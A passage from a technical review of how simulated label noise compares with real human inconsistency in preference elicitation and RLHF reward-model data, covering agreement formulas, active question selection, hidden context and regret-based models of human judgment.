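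The noise lowered pair accuracy less than exact-rank accuracy. With up to 50 options, many pairs are far apart in utility, and a rough estimate of the weights is enough to order them. Exact ranks depend on close pairs, so the same noise cut exact-rank accuracy by nearly a third.

More sessions improved accuracy at every stage. The single function's exact-rank accuracy was 14.5% after one session, 19.0% after three and 28.8% after ten. The second and third sessions together accounted for 31% of the gain from one to ten sessions in exact-rank accuracy, 42% in pair accuracy and 32% in best-option accuracy.

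Ranking more options per session also provides more information, but with more errors. The single function's best-option accuracy was 48.4% with three options per session, 51.9% with four and 50.3% with five. With error-free answers, the posterior's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 46.5% and then 51.3%. Grillo and Zappalà therefore recommend several short sessions for an inconsistent person, and found them preferable even at 15% nominal inconsistency.

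The cards added some information beyond the order alone. They raised the single function's exact-rank accuracy from 18.9% to 21.2% and its pair accuracy from 83.5% to 84.6%, with smaller gains at higher noise levels. In one small configuration without errors, allowing 50 cards instead of five raised the posterior's exact-rank accuracy from 60% to 73%. When the shocks grew in proportion to the number of cards, the gain was four percentage points and no longer statistically significant, though a gain of that size could easily go undetected in 20 runs.

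The single function beat the posterior on every measure, but the scoring favours a single function. Suppose the posterior gives one order of a pair a probability of 70%, and orders given that probability are right 70% of the time. Always choosing the more probable order scores 70%, while drawing functions from the posterior scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, although both use the same information.

### Comparison with hard constraints

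Grillo and Zappalà compared their methods with the older ones after a single session, because the older ones have no way to combine sessions that contradict each other:

| Method | Exact ranks | Pairs | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable function | 14.5% | 79.2% | 40.4% |
| Posterior sample | 12.3% | 74.8% | 33.0% |
| Hard constraints, one solution | 12.1% | 75.0% | 25.3% |
| Hard constraints, random sample | 11.7% | 71.8% | 26.7% |

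Errors explain little of this lead. With no errors, the most probable function had an exact-rank accuracy of 15.0%, compared with 13.1% for the single hard-constraint solution. At 50% inconsistency, the figures were 13.9% and 11.2%, so the lead grew from 1.9 to 2.7 points. The hard-constraint solution concentrates its weight on the few criteria that best separate the options shown, which puts it at a disadvantage even when every answer is right. Answers within a single session also cannot contradict each other, so the older methods' main weakness does not affect their results here.

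Grillo and Zappalà also prove that their methods eventually predict a person's answers almost as well as the best fixed utility function chosen in hindsight, whatever the answers are. This guarantee covers predicting the recorded answers, including wrong ones, but not recovering the true ranking. If a person consistently misread one criterion, their answers would be predictable, and the fitted utilities would reproduce the misreading.

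The simulation used only Gaussian noise, which favours the method because it closely resembles the logistic errors the method assumes. Flipping each answer with the same probability would be a harder test.

### Why active selection seeks out errors

With active selection, a program chooses each question based on the earlier answers. A common rule is to ask about the pair with the smallest predicted utility gap. If the respondent makes no errors, such a question is efficient because the program can't yet predict the answer, and either answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities.

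But people also make the most errors on close calls. As the estimate improves, the options it predicts to be tied are more likely to be truly tied, so the answers become close to random. A method that treats these answers as hard constraints then depends on the least reliable answers it could have collected.

But some close calls are more informative than others. Suppose the program estimates that accuracy and brevity have equal weight, while the true weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A question that trades one unit of accuracy for one unit of brevity has a true gap of 0.1, and the respondent chooses the better option 52% of the time. If the question trades ten units for ten, the gap is 1 and the figure rises to 73%. The program predicts a tie in both cases, but the second answer gives much more information about the weights. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) similarly warns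 that answers become ambiguous when the two options are too close together.

Zilberstein and colleagues simulated a respondent with six weights and added a uniform random error between −δ and δ to the utility of one option, so an answer could be wrong only if the utility gap between the options was at most δ. Without errors, a binary search method needed about as few questions as their own method, which first narrows down the weights with hard constraints and then eliminates candidates by sorting. With errors, the binary search method deteriorated most, and their own method had 30% less error in the fitted weights. This kind of noise rules out careless mistakes on easy questions, so neither method was tested against them.

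Active selection also makes noise experiments harder to design, because two methods that ask different questions can't share a set of flipped comparisons, and one flip can change every later question. *LevelFirst* (2026), a study of grouping images by asking a simulated user ten questions, draws one random number for each position in the sequence and reuses it for every flip rate. This keeps part of the chance variation equal, even though the questions may differ.

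### Noise in the answers and noise in the weights

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested active selection with two sources of inconsistency. Their motivating example was a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Each simulated person had between 3 and 15 weights, one per feature, drawn at random between −1 and 1. Each answered 5 to 50 comparisons, and the researchers measured how often the fitted weights predicted the person's choices in 1,000 further comparisons. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

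With response noise, the person calculates both utilities correctly, but a Gaussian error then shifts the difference between them. With preference noise, the person draws new weights around a central set for every question, so they might care more about waiting time in one question and more about life years gained in the next.

Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two active methods. The first picked the pair with the smallest predicted gap out of 1,000 random pairs. The second picked the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. Without noise, both active methods did better than random questions.

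With response noise, the second method kept its advantage over random questions even when the errors were large. At a standard deviation of σ = 2, it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The smallest-gap method was ahead only when the errors were small. With preference noise, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level above zero.

The formulas suggest a reason. Let x be the list of feature differences between the two options, |x| its length, w the person's central weights and d the number of features. The probability of choosing the option that is better under the central weights is

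response noise: Φ(|w·x| / σ)

preference noise: Φ(√d |w·x| / (σ|x|))

Doubling all the feature differences doubles the gap w·x. With response noise, this makes the answer more reliable, as in the example with ten units of accuracy and brevity. With preference noise, |x| also doubles, which cancels the effect. An active method can therefore reduce the effect of response noise by choosing pairs of options that differ greatly in their features but are close in overall value, but this doesn't work if the weights vary.

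The two noise settings aren't equally strong. With five features drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, response noise at σ = 2 would reverse about 12% of answers to random pairs, and preference noise at σ = 1 would reverse about 21%. Part of the lost advantage may therefore come from the higher error rate. Tuning both types of noise to the same flip rate, as Gao and colleagues did for language models, would isolate the effect of the error source.

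Keswani and colleagues also reduced the noise over time, dividing σ by the square root of the number of questions asked so far, as if people settled into the task. This greatly increased the active methods' lead over random questions under response noise. Under preference noise, the active methods were still ahead only if the noise was small.

A lasting change of mind was harder to handle. In another simulation, the person switched to entirely new weights partway through the 50 questions. With five features, the uncertainty-based method overtook random questions within 20 questions of the switch, on average. With ten features, both active methods did no better than random questions after the switch, and sometimes did worse, because they still chose questions based partly on answers that reflected the old weights.

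## How simulated noise compares with real human inconsistency

A simulated respondent makes whatever errors the researcher programs into it. Results from such simulations apply to people only if people make similar errors, at similar rates and on similar questions. It isn't obvious what counts as an error, because people contradict themselves, disagree with each other, and give different answers from experts or other references. Flipping a preference label can imitate any of these, although they have different causes and very different rates.

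### Three rates from one survey

*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) reports data that give all three rates for the same people. The researchers asked 3,510 professors at US universities where they would like to publish. Each professor listed journals and conferences, then answered an average of 46 comparisons between venues on that list. The researchers fitted a ranking to each person's answers, and another to the pooled answers from each of 13 fields.

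Only 3.3% of the professors' choices contradicted their own rankings, but they disagreed with colleagues much more often. A field's ranking, fitted without the answers of the professor being predicted, correctly predicted between 66.5% of choices (in computer science) and 79.2% (in economics), so 21% to 34% of choices went against the field. The professors also chose the venue with the lower Journal Impact Factor, a citation-based score, in 36% of the comparisons where both venues had one. If a researcher treated the impact factor as the correct answer, the professors' error rate would be about 11 times the rate at which they contradicted themselves.

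The 3.3% probably understates how often people slip, because the survey never repeated a question and the researchers tested each ranking on the same answers they had used to fit it. If someone slips when comparing two venues they rank next to each other, the fitted ranking may reverse the two, and no contradiction appears. Respondents could also declare a tie or undo an answer.

A single flip rate for everyone fits these data badly. If each of 46 answers had an independent 3.3% chance of contradicting the ranking, 21% of respondents would have no contradictions, but the actual share was 55.7%. Part of the difference may come from people who answered more or fewer questions than average, or from slips that caused several contradictions at once.

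### Contradictions about less preferred venues

Van Buskirk and colleagues also compared the contradictions with those of simulated respondents who answered at random. Each simulated respondent had the same list of venues as a real one, answered the same number of comparisons and was as likely to declare a tie. The same program selected the pairs, which matters because after the first round it matches winners with winners and losers with losers.

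The researchers placed each person's venues on a scale from 0 (least preferred) to 1 (most preferred). In contradictory pairs, the higher-ranked venue averaged 0.51 for real respondents and 0.60 for simulated ones. Real contradictions therefore tended to involve less preferred venues than contradictions produced by random answers. The researchers attribute this to people having less settled preferences about those venues.

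Gap-dependent noise could reproduce this pattern if the venues at the bottom of a list are closer in utility than those at the top. Feature-dependent noise could too, if people know less about the venues they like less. The survey can't distinguish the two. Random answering is an extreme baseline, equivalent to a flip rate of 50%. A more informative simulation would start from each person's fitted ranking, flip answers uniformly until 3.3% of them contradict the refitted ranking, and then check where in the ranking the contradictions occur.

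### Rates for AI responses

People are less consistent when they compare AI responses. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their choices after three days. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people recruited online compared pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

The same 50 people were also tested on whether they would notice a flip. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the page that asked them to justify their choice presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant praised the wrong response as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Asking annotators to explain their choices is therefore an unreliable way to catch recording errors. But the 91% of swaps they missed isn't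 a flip rate, because the page didn't show the two responses side by side, and someone who missed a swap could still make the same choice again.

| Comparison | Disagreement | Can a flip rate represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's answers, three days apart | 32% | Yes, if the changes are random |
| Professors' choices and their own rankings | 3.3% | Partly, because the fit hides some slips |
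| Professors' choices and their field's ranking | 21% to 34% | Only if everyone in the field has the same preferences |
| New participants and existing HH-RLHF labels | 44% | Only with shared preferences and independent errors |
| Students and an expert's reward function for backflips | Nearly 40% | Only if the students used the expert's criteria |
| Professors' choices and impact factors | 36% | No, because nobody asked them to maximise citations |

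### What 73% agreement implies

Researchers often convert the agreement between annotators into a flip rate. Solving the agreement formula for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

where A is the share of questions on which two annotators agree. At A = 0.73, the square root is 0.678 and ε is 16%. This holds only if the annotators have the same preferences, make errors independently, and are equally likely to be wrong on every question. Very different situations also lead to 73% agreement:

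| Situation | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Same preferences, independent errors at 16% on every question | 16% |
| Same preferences, guessing on 54% of questions and no errors on the rest | 27% |
| Same preferences, but a misleading feature reverses everyone's judgment on 20% of questions, with independent slips at 16% on all of them | 30% |
| No errors, but tastes split 84 to 16 on every question | 0% |

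In the second row, the annotators always agree on 46% of the questions and agree by chance on half of the others, which adds up to 73%. The conversion therefore gives too low a result when errors concentrate on hard questions. In the third row, the misleading feature doesn't affect agreement because it misleads everyone in the same way. If all annotators favored longer responses, for instance, you couldn't tell from how often they agreed.

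Differences in taste make the conversion too high. Let T be the share of questions on which two annotators really have the same preference. If each also makes independent errors at rate ε, then

2A − 1 = (2T − 1)(1 − 2ε)²

With 73% agreement, the flip rate is 16% if T is 100%, 12% if T is 90%, 6% if T is 80%, and zero if T is 73%. We can't tell which of these is right from agreement alone.

Comparing annotators with experts raises another problem, because the two groups may make errors at different rates. The earlier estimate of 25% errors in HH-RLHF assumes that researchers and annotators make errors equally often. If the researchers were always right, their 63% agreement with the annotators would mean the annotators were wrong 37% of the time. Under the equal-error assumption, the 56.1% agreement in the newer study implies an error rate of 33%, a third estimate for labels in the same dataset.

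### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions can separate annotators' errors from real differences in preference. Suppose annotators give the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 10%. If two different annotators agree 73% of the time, the formula gives 2T − 1 = 0.46/0.64, so T, the rate at which their actual preferences agree, is 86%. They really disagree on 14% of the questions, and errors account for the rest of the 27% observed disagreement. This works only for errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If someone misreads a question the same way both times, the calculation counts the misreading as a preference.

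The interval between the two answers also matters, because people can change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same comparisons ten times over two weeks. It varied the order of the patients and of their features, so a person who always picked the patient on the left would not count as stable. The paper warns that because the answers were unstable, AI tools built on them might not match people's moral values.

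*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six kidney comparisons in every session and asked each of them twice within a session. Changes within a session are mostly slips, while more frequent changes between sessions suggest that people have reconsidered. For example, 90% agreement within a session implies a flip rate of about 5%. If agreement fell to 80% between sessions, the formula would put T at 87.5%, so the person would have changed her mind on about one question in eight. Random flips can simulate slips, but simulating a change of mind requires giving the simulated person new utilities.

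Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough to estimate that person's consistency, but this seems optimistic. With 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 82%, the standard error is nearly nine percentage points. Pooling all 500 repeats would reduce it to 1.7 points, so this design can measure a group's consistency much better than it can identify unreliable individuals.

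### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

If human errors were random, removing the least consistent people should make a majority vote more secure but rarely change its result. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 individual prompts from 0 to 100 rather than comparing them.

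For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of their ratings chosen at random

They then simulated panels of five raters drawn from all raters, the more consistent half, or the less consistent half. They labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

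According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but the effect appears smaller in the appendix. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half gave a different majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels. Li, Mire and colleagues had also deliberately selected many borderline prompts, whose majority label is easy to change.

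The differences between the two halves suggest a systematic cause. The more consistent raters rated harm 13 points higher on average, and a person's inconsistency correlated with their average rating at −0.65. Symmetric errors around a shared opinion wouldn't normally produce such a difference. Because the scale ends at 100, random errors can lower the average rating of very harmful prompts, but they wouldn't usually push it below 50.

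These differences may not be errors. The measure of inconsistency never compares two answers to the same question, and the prompts within a theme range from harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 100 has a high variance within the theme, while someone who rates both at 100 has none. The "inconsistent" raters may therefore include people who distinguish more carefully between prompts, and some of the "consistent" ones may react only to the topic. The result shows that the choice of raters shifts the labels in one direction, which uniform flips can't imitate, but it doesn't show which group is right.

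Another analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues shows both random and systematic variation. They looked at pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words:

| Request | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 and 65 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48 and 49 |
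| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6 and 6 |

For the app, many people gave very different ratings, but the differences cancelled out. Random noise could imitate this. For the reactor, one wording raised the average by 15 points, so adding more raters wouldn't remove the effect. Part of the increase may be justified, since the two requests were similar but not identical.

Some ratings may not reflect any opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with AI systems, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical responses differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as reflecting no underlying preference. These included all 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings, partly because the classification took the type of content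 into account. A simulation could represent such answers as coin tosses, but only on the kinds of questions where people have no preference.

### Criteria missing from the data

One objection to simulated noise is that many apparent errors are correct answers to a question the dataset doesn't fully describe. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the fitted utility. This may include who answered, what instructions they had, or something they could see that wasn't in the model's input. In HH-RLHF, for example, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction that applied to each choice.

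Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Some students want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, and the others prefer different content. If 80% of the students have high incomes and don't want this information, the dataset looks exactly like one in which every student prefers not to hear about the grant but 20% of the answers were flipped. A researcher who corrected for those supposed flips would get an infinite utility gap against mentioning the grant, because the correction treats every low-income student's answer as an error.

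The majority's preference may also be the wrong one to follow. If the information lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2 (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). The choices alone can't reveal this, because they show what each student prefers but not by how much.

Random noise is a kind of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if the hidden variable is a new random fluctuation for each option, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The objection is therefore strongest when the context is stable and someone could record it. The same students would give the same answers if asked again, and splitting the data by income would remove the disagreement.

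It is unclear how much real disagreement personal characteristics can explain. In Li, Mire and colleagues' data, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal characteristics explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included their combinations, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the remaining variation could come from unmeasured context or random error.

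### A wrong model of how people judge

Choices can also look noisy because the researcher has the right reward but the wrong model of how people use it. When people compare clips of robot behaviour, researchers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. In a task without chance events,

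regret = best total possible from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best total possible from its end)

Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal and loses 1 point for every step until it gets there. In clip A it takes three steps towards the goal. In clip B it takes three steps away and picks up a coin worth 1 point.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward during the clip | −3 | −2 |
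| Steps left to the goal | 7 | 13 |
| Regret | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 | −10 − (−2 − 13) = 5 |

Clip B has the higher total reward, but clip A has the lower regret. A Bradley-Terry respondent who judges by regret chooses A more than 99% of the time. A researcher who checked the respondent's answers against total reward would count nearly all of them as flips, although the respondent rarely makes a mistake in judging regret. Repeating the question wouldn't remove these flips, because the respondent would almost always give the same answer.

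Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real human choices better than total reward did. Choices based on regret could explain some of the contradictions in the robot-hand datasets described earlier, where human choices went against the simulator's reward more than half the time.

Regret also depends on what a person thinks the robot could have done. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that beliefs about an agent's abilities influence the preferences people report. For example, two people who both want a robot to arrive quickly might disagree about a clip of it taking a long ramp. The one who thinks it can't climb stairs won't blame it for taking the ramp, but the one who knows it can might choose the other clip.

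*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be led to answer the way a preference model assumes. If they can, without any change in what they value, then part of the measured "noise" depends on how the researcher asks the question.

### Noise as a stress test

A researcher can accept both objections and still defend simple noise, because a stress test doesn't have to resemble normal use. The researcher knows which labels were flipped, so the test can show whether a correction works as its formula predicts, or which of two methods gets worse faster as noise increases.

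If a method can't recover the utilities even when it knows the exact flip rate, there is little reason to trust it with human errors. But a method that handles one kind of simulated noise may still fail on another. RIME usually did better than PEBBLE with uniform flips, yet on one task patterned noise stopped RIME from learning while PEBBLE still made progress.

The flip rate is a poor measure of how severe a test is. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed 30% of the labels in two ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-gap pairs changed how the smaller reward model ordered 23% of the test pairs, while reversing the small-gap pairs changed 40%, almost as many as random flips at a rate of 50%. Reversing all the small-gap pairs exaggerates the effect of human errors, though, because even someone who guessed would reverse only half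 of them.

A test with uniform flips therefore doesn't justify a statement such as "human data contain 25% noise, and our method tolerates 30%." The 25% may come from an agreement rate that mixes differences in taste with errors, and the 30% applies only to errors in random places. Some real errors also don't come from people. *Aligning to Illusions* mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that affected the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone found it only by inspecting the data months after its release.

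The defence fails completely when the inconsistency comes from hidden context, because there is no single clean label to recover. In the Pell Grant example, if a test used the majority's choice as the clean label, a method that ignored every low-income student would get a perfect score.

Simulated noise could be made more realistic, and Ghafouri and colleagues are open to noise models that include systematic effects such as wording. A researcher could repeat some comparisons in a human dataset, measure how often answers change for different utility gaps and types of content, and give a simulated respondent the same rates. If the researcher divides the questions into ten groups and answers change about 20% of the time, estimating each group's rate to within five percentage points would take about 2,600 repeats in total, or $1,300 at the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example.
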